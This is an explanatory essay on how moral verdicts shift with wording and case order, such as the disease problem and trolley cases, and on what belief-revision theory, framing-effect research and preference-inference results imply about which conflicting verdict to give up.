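# Deciding which verdict to give up when moral judgments conflict across framings

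## What does it mean for moral judgments to conflict across framings?

People often make different moral judgments about the same act when its description changes, or when they have just read about another act. Psychologists call this a framing effect. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns it under another, at least one of the judgments seems to be mistaken, and the person has to decide which to give up.

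The best-known example is the disease problem. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked two groups of people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. Each group chose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
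|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that no one will | 72% |
| "Die" (155 people) | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will | 22% |

The two rows differ only in wording. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both rows, and likewise the gamble. Within each row, both programmes have an expected result of 200 survivors, so preferring either one is not odd. It is odd that the majority preference reverses with the wording.

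Kahneman and Tversky trace the reversal to the reference point, the state of affairs against which people measure an outcome. In the "saved" version, the reference point is that the disease kills all 600 people, so every survivor counts as a gain. In the "die" version, the reference point is that nobody has died, so every death counts as a loss. The value people attach to gains grows more slowly than the gains themselves, so saving 200 people feels worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the certain programme. Losses follow the same pattern, so the deaths of 400 people feel more than two-thirds as bad as the deaths of 600, which favours the gamble.

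The reversal also appears when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents were typically puzzled when they saw their two answers. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent.

### The basic terms

A framing is one way of presenting a case, including the wording, the reference point and any cases that come before. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a change of framing while the morally relevant facts stay the same. Psychologists often reserve the term for effects of wording, but Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, follows the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in also applying it to the order of cases. A verdict is a judgment that a particular act is right, wrong, better or worse.

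Invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a case receive the same verdict. Kahneman and Tversky state it for preferences: two versions of a problem that people recognise as equivalent when shown together should lead to the same preference when shown separately.

We can apply invariance only after establishing that two descriptions are equivalent. The claim that two framings present cases with no morally relevant difference is the equivalence premise, and it is a moral claim. Arithmetic can establish that 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, but not that nothing else about the two descriptions matters. The premise is sometimes beyond dispute, as in Demaree-Cotton's example of a scenario that one person hears in a Scottish accent and another does not. In other cases it is harder to establish. In one experiment that she reviews, 19% of lay people judged that "you" would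 be morally obliged to shoot one person to save a group, while 53% judged that "Jim" would be. She doubts that this is a framing effect. People know a good deal about their own motives, feelings and abilities and nothing about Jim's, and some of that knowledge may bear on what each of them ought to do.

### Wording effects and order effects

Much of the research uses two imaginary cases from a philosophical literature that goes back to Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. Pulling a lever will send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Either act kills one person and saves five.

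A wording effect occurs when the verdict on a single case changes with how the case is described. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half of their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half dilemmas with identical outcomes worded in terms of saving. People were more willing to pull the lever in the switch case when asked about saving the five than when asked about killing the one.

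In an order effect, the wording of the case stays the same and only the preceding case differs. Demaree-Cotton reports an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello in which 94% of participants found it acceptable to turn the trolley when they read the switch case first, compared with 78% of those who read the footbridge case first. Verdicts on the footbridge case hardly changed (46% and 48% found pushing acceptable). Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, found the same asymmetry with a series of five cases. The share who said that the agent should not turn the trolley in the switch case was 32% when the most agreeable case came first and 68% when the least agreeable came first. Verdicts on the footbridge case again hardly changed, with 76% and 80% against pushing. The study had only 25 people in each order, so its percentages are rough, but the direction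 of the effect agrees with other work, and professional philosophers show order effects too.

A framing effect occurs when a person's verdict on the same case, such as turning the trolley at the switch, changes with how the case is framed. Approving of turning the trolley while condemning pushing the man is not a framing effect, because these are two different acts and there may be a good reason for treating them differently.

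### Formal and practical inconsistency

Formal inconsistency means accepting both a claim and its denial. A conflict across framings becomes formal only with some additional steps. Suppose that a person accepts all of the following:

1. Turning the trolley is wrong in the "kill" version.
2. Turning the trolley is not wrong in the "save" version.
3. The two versions do not differ in any morally relevant way.
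4. Cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way deserve the same verdict.

Statements 1, 3 and 4 imply that turning the trolley is wrong in the "save" version, which contradicts statement 2. Few people would reject statement 4. Statement 3 is the equivalence premise, and without it there is no contradiction.

Practical inconsistency is a looser notion, which Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, takes from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. Two responses to a pair of similar cases are practically inconsistent when nobody could act on both if the two cases were really one. The responses can be emotions or motives as well as beliefs.

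Paulo illustrates this with a real episode from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at the door of a Norwegian family. The mother very reluctantly concluded that they had to surrender him, because the Nazis would murder them all if they discovered him. Her son Marius then asked what she would want another family to do if he were in Jan's position in Oslo. The thought of sacrificing Marius repelled her, and she changed her mind because she could see no morally relevant difference between him and Jan. Her two responses concerned different people and so did not directly contradict each other, but they conflicted because she took the cases to be alike.

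Most conflicts across framings start as practical conflicts. A person who picks the certain programme when the options are described as lives "saved", but the gamble when they are described as people who "die", may never have noticed that both wordings describe the same programmes. The conflict becomes a formal contradiction once the person notices this and accepts that the difference in wording has no moral importance.

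### Group differences and individual contradictions

An experiment can establish a framing effect without showing that any individual is inconsistent. Each of the 307 people in the disease problem's published figures answered only one version, so nobody gave two answers that could conflict. Kahneman and Tversky found a gap of 50 percentage points between the two groups.

If the groups were otherwise alike, that gap means that at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording. The true share could be higher, because some people may go against the trend, taking the gamble when lives are "saved" and the certain programme when people "die". In the group totals, their reversals cancel out reversals in the usual direction, so percentages of 72 and 22 are compatible with any share of reversals from 50% to 94%.

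This matters for estimates of how many verdicts are frame-determined, meaning that the same person would have reversed them if only the framing had changed. Demaree-Cotton estimates the share by subtraction. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other call an act right, she infers that 70% of verdicts depend on the framing. Using this method on published experiments on moral judgment, she finds that an average of about 20% of verdicts are frame-determined. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person's verdict depends on the framing. They are right, because the subtraction gives the true share only if nobody's verdict shifts in the opposite direction, so her 20% is a minimum. As Demaree-Cotton acknowledges, group totals also don't show whether everyone reverses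 a fifth of the time or a fifth of the people always reverse.

Researchers can observe contradictions directly only by showing both framings to the same person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot alone accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects, and they report that their results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable. They say that all earlier work on moral framing compared separate groups. This seems too strong, because McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, counted 19 articles that tested the same people under both framings.

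In a more recent study, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The study was mainly about what people do when they reconsider such cases, but in the first round the two ratings already differed in 62% of the pairs. That figure includes gaps of a single point, and the average gap across all pairs was only about one point. Many of these people probably gave the same verdict on whether an act was wrong and differed only in how wrong they rated it.

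People also change their answers when the framing stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart and in the same order, changing only the characters' names. Nearly half of the ratings changed. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Few of these changes look like considered changes of mind, since participants who had shifted once were more likely to shift again in a third round.

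Some of the mismatches in any within-person study are therefore ordinary fluctuation, so the 62% can't be read as the share of verdicts that framing changed. Separating the effect of framing from fluctuation requires a comparison group that sees the same framing twice. Experiments that compare separate groups avoid this problem, because random fluctuation affects both groups alike and does not by itself create a difference between them. They are better than within-person studies for showing that framing causes a change, though less useful for identifying who contradicts themselves.

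### How large the effects are

The broadest estimate comes from McDonald and colleagues, who pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants from 109 published articles. They looked only at valence framing, which describes options by their good outcomes (lives saved) or their bad ones (lives lost). They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

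The pooled effect was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) in experiments that compared separate groups and 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89) in within-person experiments. The authors warn against comparing the two figures. The within-person figure uses a different standard deviation, that of each person's change between framings, so its larger size does not mean that people are more susceptible when they see both framings.

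Both figures are probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were largely missing from the published record, and suspiciously many results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues used a standard procedure to fill in the 93 studies that seemed to be missing, the between-group estimate fell to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28). If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a random member of the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Still, there is little doubt that the effect exists. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts the solid record of framing research with that of research on priming, the influence of subtle cues on behaviour, where replications have failed badly.

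The disease problem is not typical. A split of 72% to 22% corresponds to a d of roughly 1.2, more than twice the average of 0.55 for published tests of the same problem. It also dominates the meta-analysis, where 116 of the 243 effect sizes came from the original problem and another 91 from modified versions, leaving 36 for all other scenarios. The original question was which programme people would favour, not which one was morally right, so Demaree-Cotton left the problem out of her own survey.

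The meta-analysis does not cover order effects. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which reading a pushing case first moved the average rating of a switch case by half a point on a seven-point scale. A shift that small would not change most people's verdicts, but it can reverse the verdict of anyone who was already close to the line between right and wrong.

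## Why does finding a conflict not show which judgment is mistaken?

A contradiction shows that at least one of the beliefs behind it is false, but not which one. The conflict over the switch case rests on four beliefs: turning the trolley is wrong when described as killing one person, it is not wrong when described as saving five, the two descriptions are of the same act, and the same act deserves one verdict. The four cannot all be true, but dropping any one leaves three that are consistent.

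| Belief dropped | What the person can then think |
|---|---|
| Wrong as "killing" | Turning the trolley is not wrong, and the talk of killing misled her |
| Not wrong as "saving" | Turning the trolley is wrong, and the talk of saving misled her |
| Same act | The descriptions pick out two different acts, and only one of them is wrong |
| One verdict per act | An act can be wrong under one description and not wrong under another |

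Someone who is sure of the last two beliefs has to give up one of her verdicts. Giving up either one would restore consistency, and she could offer the same kind of excuse for whichever verdict she gave up.

### What the theory of belief revision adds

Logicians' standard theory of how to repair a set of beliefs is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its guiding idea, which is that people should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Here that means giving up one of the four beliefs, but it could be any of them.

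Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment to decide which to give up. The more useful a belief is in inquiry or deliberation, the more entrenched it is, and the least entrenched belief is given up first. For example, we should normally keep a law of nature rather than a report of a single fact, because the law explains more. By that standard, the general belief that an act deserves only one verdict is more entrenched than either verdict on the trolley. But both verdicts concern the same act, and neither obviously explains more than the other.

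Gärdenfors also set formal conditions that any ranking must meet. One is that a belief must be at least as entrenched as any belief that implies it, since nobody can consistently reject the implied belief and keep the one that implies it. Neither trolley verdict implies the other, so this condition doesn't rank them. The remaining conditions don't either, because they concern the logical relations between beliefs and not their subject matter. A person must therefore supply the ranking. *Belief Revision*, a paper on the philosopher John Pollock's website, also objects that logic does not determine which beliefs to reject and that the rankings could simply reflect personal preferences.

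If the two verdicts are equally entrenched, under the theory a person may keep only the beliefs that the best repairs share. One repair drops the "killing" verdict and the other drops the "saving" verdict. The only beliefs they share are that the act is the same and that it deserves one verdict, so she is left with no verdict on turning the trolley.

The original AGM model doesn't work well for someone who already holds all four beliefs. It assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent people would believe the same things. Later models avoid this by using a belief base, which contains only the beliefs a person holds independently of others. Restoring consistency then means removing enough of the "more dispensable" beliefs, but someone still has to specify which beliefs those are.

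The original model can handle someone who meets the framings one at a time, but her final verdict then depends on the order of presentation, which is itself a framing. An AGM revision always accepts the new belief and removes older beliefs where needed to keep the set consistent. Suppose a person reads the "killing" description first and judges the act wrong, then reads the "saving" description and accepts that it is not wrong. If she won't give up the other two beliefs, she has to drop her first verdict. If she had read the descriptions in the opposite order, she would have ended up judging the act wrong. A variant called semi-revision lets her reject the new belief unless it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts, but that again requires a ranking.

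Ranking two verdicts by how strongly each one strikes her calls for caution, even though it is the obvious method. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) argues that even if framing rarely changes which moral intuitions people have, we still need to account for its effect on how strong those intuitions are. If the "killing" verdict feels more compelling, the wording may be the reason.

### What the size of a framing effect tells a person

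Experiments can show how many people's verdicts depend on the framing, but not which verdict is mistaken. In Demaree-Cotton's invented example, 90% of people call an act right under framing A and 20% under framing B. If nobody would say "wrong" under A and "right" under B, then out of every 100 people, 20 would say "right" under both framings, 10 would say "wrong" under both, and 70 would say "right" under A and "wrong" under B.

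Those 70 have frame-determined verdicts. How likely it is that a particular answer is frame-determined depends on the answer:

| Answer | People per 100 who give it | Of these, how many would have reversed | Chance that the answer is frame-determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" under A | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| "Wrong" under A | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| "Right" under B | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| "Wrong" under B | 80 | 70 | 88% |

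Demaree-Cotton uses the average, 70%, but notes that the chance is higher for answers that the framing favours and zero for the others. She thinks the average is the right figure for judging moral verdicts in general, because outside a laboratory people rarely know whether a framing is affecting them or in which direction.

The zeros depend heavily on the assumption that nobody goes against the trend. The percentages would be the same if 80 people followed the framing and 10 did the opposite. Then everyone who said "wrong" under A and half of those who said "right" under B would have reversed their answers.

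Leaving aside random fluctuation, someone who has answered "right" under A and "wrong" under B, as each framing favours, is one of the 70. The figures of 78% and 88% no longer apply to her, because they were estimates for people who had given only one answer. Both her verdicts are certainly frame-determined, so she can't choose between them by asking which is more likely to be frame-determined.

Her answers don't tell her whether the act is right, either. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. If she follows the framing, she would have said "right" under A and "wrong" under B whether or not the act was right. So if she started out thinking the chances were even, she should still think so. That would change if she had reason to believe that this framing sways people more easily when the act is right, say, than when it is wrong, but the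 percentages don't provide such a reason.

The experiment also doesn't show which framing produces more mistakes. If the act is right, 10% of people are mistaken under A and 80% under B, but if it is wrong, 90% are mistaken under A and 20% under B. The recorded answers are the same in both cases. It is a separate question whether the verdicts of the 30 people unaffected by the framing are evidence.

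This also limits what we can conclude from real experiments. Demaree-Cotton estimates that framing leaves about 80% of verdicts unchanged, and she suggests that this may be reliable enough for a moral intuition to be justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it. But her figure measures stability, and a stable verdict can be mistaken under both framings. If the two framings are equally common, the unstable 20% of verdicts are correct half the time. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 10%, if all the stable verdicts are mistaken, to 90%, if they are all correct.

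Real framing effects are usually much smaller than the one in the invented example. A split of 90% to 20% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 2.1, more than four times the average that McDonald and colleagues found for separate groups, even before they corrected for missing studies. But even a modest effect can account for most of the answers on the less popular side. In the experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, putting the footbridge case first cut acceptance of turning the trolley from 94% to 78%. On the same assumption as before, only 17% of the people who accepted turning it after reading the switch case first (16 out of 94) would have rejected it if the footbridge case had come first. Of those who rejected it after reading the footbridge case first, 73% (16 out of 22) would have accepted it if the switch case had come first. The higher percentage doesn't show that rejecting it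 is the mistake, because the people who would have switched could have been mistaken to accept it.

### Why watching a person's behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person cares about most. Knowing this might help us tell which of her verdicts is mistaken. If she cares most about saving lives, for instance, the word "killing" may have led her astray.

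In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system tries to work out what people want by observing what they do. This is difficult because people don't always do what would best serve their aims. The system has to infer both a person's values and how she gets from values to actions, including her biases.

The paper represents these with three mathematical objects:

- The policy, π, gives the person's action in every situation. It is all that the observer can see.
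- The reward function, R, stands for her values. It assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1.
- The planner, p, takes any reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of her rationality and all of her biases.

A planner p and a reward function R explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that he already knows the whole policy and so can predict everything she will do.

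Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. So whatever values we attribute to a person, some set of biases would make someone with those values behave exactly as she does. Further observation can't help, because the observer already knows all of her behaviour.

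#### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy on explanations of a person's behavior, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person has no values and just carries out her policy. In another, she is perfectly rational and values doing whatever she does.

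Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. Let −R be the reward function that values everything R disvalues, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p treats its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who pursues her values fairly well behaves exactly like a person with the opposite values who pursues them disastrously. The second description is only two minus signs longer, so simplicity gives no real reason to prefer the first.

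They also argue that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about human biases. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way of producing the behaviour. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture, since it requires only a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

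#### Two readings of one framing effect

At least two explanations fit a person who condemns turning the trolley when the description mentions killing but accepts it when the description mentions saving.

| | "Killing" misleads her | "Saving" misleads her |
|---|---|---|
| What she values most | Saving as many people as possible | Not killing anyone |
| Verdict that fits her values | Not wrong | Wrong |
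| Her bias | Talk of killing makes her condemn acts that she would otherwise accept | Talk of saving makes her accept acts that she would otherwise condemn |
| Answer to the "killing" description | Wrong | Wrong |
| Answer to the "saving" description | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Each explanation attributes one value and one bias to her, and both explanations predict the same answers. Neither is absurd, so excluding the strange planners that the theorem allows would not break the tie.

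A third description can help separate the two explanations only with a further assumption. Suppose that she also condemns the act when the description mentions neither killing nor saving. The second explanation already fits this verdict, whereas the first needs another bias. But the first can be kept simple by supposing that she values saving as many people as possible and reports the opposite of what she values unless someone mentions saving. Nearly everyone would rightly dismiss this, but doing so assumes that people's verdicts usually reflect their values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. Such assumptions are about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which values are likely, and observation alone cannot establish them. They don't think that the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and they often agree, so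 they must share many of these assumptions.

Their example of anchoring bias shows how much depends on these assumptions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Hardly anyone would say these people wanted to pay according to their social security numbers, so we call the effect a bias, but that doesn't tell us what they would have paid without it. Similarly, two people can agree that the wording biased someone's judgment of the trolley case and disagree about what her unbiased judgment would have been.

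*Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that we attribute preferences to people to learn what would satisfy them, rather than to make predictions. The two explanations of the trolley verdicts predict the same answers, but someone trying to act on the woman's values would pull the lever under one explanation and leave it alone under the other.

The theorem is about what a person values, which may not be what is right. If her values are mistaken, knowing which verdict fits them would not tell her whether turning the trolley is wrong.

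### What could break the tie

To decide which verdict to give up, we need information that supports one more than the other. Repeating the experiment with more people doesn't provide it, because that only gives a more precise estimate of how far apart the answers are under the two framings.

A factual misunderstanding would be the easiest mistake to identify. If someone read about saving five people and did not notice that another person would die, she would have a good reason to give up the verdict she reached under that description. Such a misunderstanding does not explain the results of Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley experiment because, as Demaree-Cotton notes, all the participants knew that five people would live and one would die.

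Knowing what each verdict rests on can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote in favour, but Bob no longer does. Similarly, if a person accepts turning the trolley only because she assumes the man on the side track agreed to the risk, she should give up that verdict on learning that he didn't, but someone who accepts it for other reasons need not.

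We could also check how each framing performs in cases where we already know the answer. Suppose that "killing" and "saving" descriptions had conflicted in ten earlier cases, and the "killing" verdict later proved mistaken in eight. That would be a reason to distrust the "killing" verdict in a new case of the same kind. But such a record would be hard to compile for moral questions. As Demaree-Cotton says, there is no broad consensus on which moral claims are true, so we would have to rely on cases clear enough that hardly anyone disputes them. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has little or no effect on strongly held attitudes, so these cases would probably produce few conflicts to learn from.

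We could also ask the person which of her verdicts she stands by after thinking it over. Her answer is more evidence, but it can depend on framing too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also describe Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

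We would still need assumptions even if we knew more about the brain. In a discussion under a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a person's brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a way of sorting the model's contents into beliefs, preferences and biases. Suppose a brain scan showed that the word "killing" had set off a strong emotional reaction just before someone condemned turning the trolley. The scan would not show whether the emotion had distorted her judgment or was a response to something that matters morally and that the word "saving" had led her to overlook.

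## Must either judgment be given up, or both?

Someone whose verdicts conflict can give up one of them, keep both if the two descriptions turn out to present different cases, or give up both and admit that she doesn't know.

### When the choice of words carries information

The equivalence premise fails if one description gives a person relevant information that the other doesn't. This can happen even when the descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that neither can be true without the other. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue for a stricter standard called information equivalence, which two descriptions meet when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker used.

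Their reason is that a listener learns from how a speaker puts a fact as well as from the fact itself, since speakers don't choose their words at random. A doctor who mentions that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, may think the treatment works better than the usual one. Psychologists call this information leakage.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, describe experiments with both speakers and listeners. In one, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with five. People tended to mention the colour whose count was higher than they would have expected.

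Suppose a listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to have either die. If she hears "black three out of six times", she should raise the probability that the die has one black side from 50% to about 70%. If she hears "white three out of six times", she should lower it to about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but she would be wrong to treat them alike.

In another experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then placed either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table, as requested. They were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when the request was for a half-empty cup than when it was for a half-full one. Follow-up questions showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

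Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Earlier research had found that people gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead had participants read about either a brilliant team or an incompetent one, with the same success rate, and then describe it to a supervisor. Those who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely to mention its successes. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker admires the team.

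An experiment on basketball suggests that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report that people valued a player more after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, which make the player look better by comparison. A third group read both percentages, rather than just one, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more when that estimate came from someone who had read "made".

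Similarly, if a bystander describes turning the trolley as "killing a man" rather than "saving five people", a listener may infer that he disapproves. His disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong only if he is a good moral judge. The inferred disapproval also gives her no reason to hold two verdicts once she has both descriptions and knows that an experimenter wrote them and assigned them at random. Leakage may explain why each verdict was reasonable when she reached it, but she now has the same information about the act whichever description she considers.

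Inferences from wording can also lead people astray. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people read a report about evidence that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some read that girls do "just as well as" boys, which hints that boys set the standard, and others read the reverse. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, people who were better at spotting such hints were more likely to think that the group presented as the standard had more natural skill. They understood the language well, but the hint led them to a conclusion that the evidence in the report didn't support.

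### Whether "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200

Whether leakage explains the disease problem is less clear. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programmes and asked them to describe each one to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could therefore infer something about a speaker's preference from how the speaker described the certain programme. But the original problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so leakage would explain the result only if using "saved" for both favours the certain one, which McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has yet established.

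The psychologist David Mandel argues instead that many people don't read the two certain programmes as the same programme. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that number. Someone who says she has ten dollars when a friend asks to borrow ten may have twelve. On this reading, "200 people will be saved" means that 200 or more will be saved, while "400 people will die" means that 200 or fewer will be. Someone who reads the numbers this way could choose the certain programme in the first case and the gamble in the second without any conflict.

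Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, summarises an experiment he published the year before, in which the 600 people were in a war-torn region. After participants chose a plan, he asked how they had interpreted the number in the plan with the certain outcome. Most (64%) read it as "at least" that number, while 30% read it as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only the "at least" readers showed a framing effect. In another version, Mandel spelled out what would happen to everyone ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). The share of "at least" readers fell to 24%, and there was no framing effect.

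Participants gave these answers after making their choice, so some may have settled on an interpretation that made the choice look sensible. Adding the word "exactly" to the options is a more direct test. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) report Mandel's results for this test alongside those from classes taught by their colleague Uri Simonsohn.

| Study | Wording of the number | Chose the certain programme ("saved") | Chose the certain programme ("die") |
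|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel | Plain | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel | "Exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes | "Exactly" | 63% | 25% |

The gap in Mandel's study fell from 32 to 16 percentage points, but he had only about 38 people per condition, so a drop of that size could easily arise by chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the study with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". The "at least" reading may explain some people's answers, but it can't be the whole explanation.

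People may also be wrong to read the numbers this way. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising framing effects*, points out that someone who misreads a number and then chooses sensibly has still made a mistake. The disease problem asks people to assume that the figures are exact scientific estimates, which favours reading 200 as exactly 200. But the description of the certain programme leaves out what happens to the other 400 people, while the description of the gamble accounts for all 600, and a reader might take the omission as a sign of uncertainty. Fisher thinks that whether this reading is correct depends on unresolved questions about what number words mean.

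A person can check whether she took the two descriptions to be about different programmes by asking whether she would still choose differently if both specified exactly 200 survivors and 400 deaths. If she would not, her original verdicts were about different programmes, and she can keep each as a verdict on the programme she had in mind. If she would, her verdicts still conflict.

### Whether opposed verdicts can both be rational

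In *Rational framing effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that a person can rationally hold opposed preferences about an act under two descriptions, even when she knows that both refer to the same act.

Bermúdez's example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who is deciding whether to kill King Duncan. Macbeth prefers doing his duty as Duncan's subject to murdering the king. He also prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. But he knows that bravely taking the throne is murdering the king. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In an ordinary cycle, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, among three different options. Macbeth has only two options, one of which is described in two ways.

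Bermúdez thinks this can be rational because each description draws attention to a different reason. Macbeth thinks of his loyalty when he describes the act as murder, and of his ambition when he describes it as taking the throne. Someone who used only one description would overlook something he cares about. Bermúdez does not defend every framing effect this way. He treats the disease problem as a simpler case, in which the wording triggers a response without bringing out a new reason.

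An obvious objection is that Macbeth's reasons don't depend on how he describes the act. Once he knows that both descriptions refer to the same act, his loyalty counts against it and his ambition counts in its favour. Changing the description may help him find these reasons, but he then has to weigh them together, because he can't both kill Duncan and spare him.

Ambition is also a poor reason for killing anyone. It explains why Macbeth is tempted, and it may matter to a theory of what he prefers, but it does little to show that the murder might be right. A better moral example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. He could describe staying as "caring for my mother" or as "leaving the fighting to others", and both descriptions mention something that matters. He has a reason to stay and a reason to go, and he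 may not know which is stronger, but it doesn't follow that staying is both right and wrong.

The same distinction applies to the trolley. "It will kill a man" is a reason against turning it, and "it will save five people" is a reason in favour. A person can accept both reasons without contradiction, but not both the verdicts "wrong" and "not wrong", because a verdict is supposed to take all the reasons into account.

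McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to Bermúdez, but they say that the theory of rational choice under unresolved conflict is far from settled, and that it would take much work to show that any particular framing effect comes from this kind of flexible thinking. Their own defence of framing effects relies on the weaker idea that a person's values may not rank every pair of options. If her values don't rank the certain programme against the gamble, she can choose one under the first wording and the other under the second without choosing anything worse by her own standards. Neither choice is then a mistake, but she hasn't judged one programme to be better in making either of them.

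Many people don't regard their own inconsistent answers as mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky reported, without giving figures, that respondents wanted to be consistent. When Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown the framing effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another agreed that they should treat the two versions alike. In a newer experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people saw both versions side by side and rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to answer them differently. Those who had answered differently averaged 1.3, and the others averaged 0.1. Reading arguments for and against consistency barely changed the ratings. These results weaken the claim that people reject framing effects on reflection, though people can be wrong about what is reasonable.

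### Suspending judgment and lowering confidence

To suspend judgment about turning the trolley is to believe neither that it is wrong nor that it is not wrong. This is the natural response if a person has only her two verdicts to go on and no reason to trust one framing more than the other. She need not suspend her other beliefs. She can still be sure, for example, that it would be wrong to turn the trolley towards the man if nobody were on the main track.

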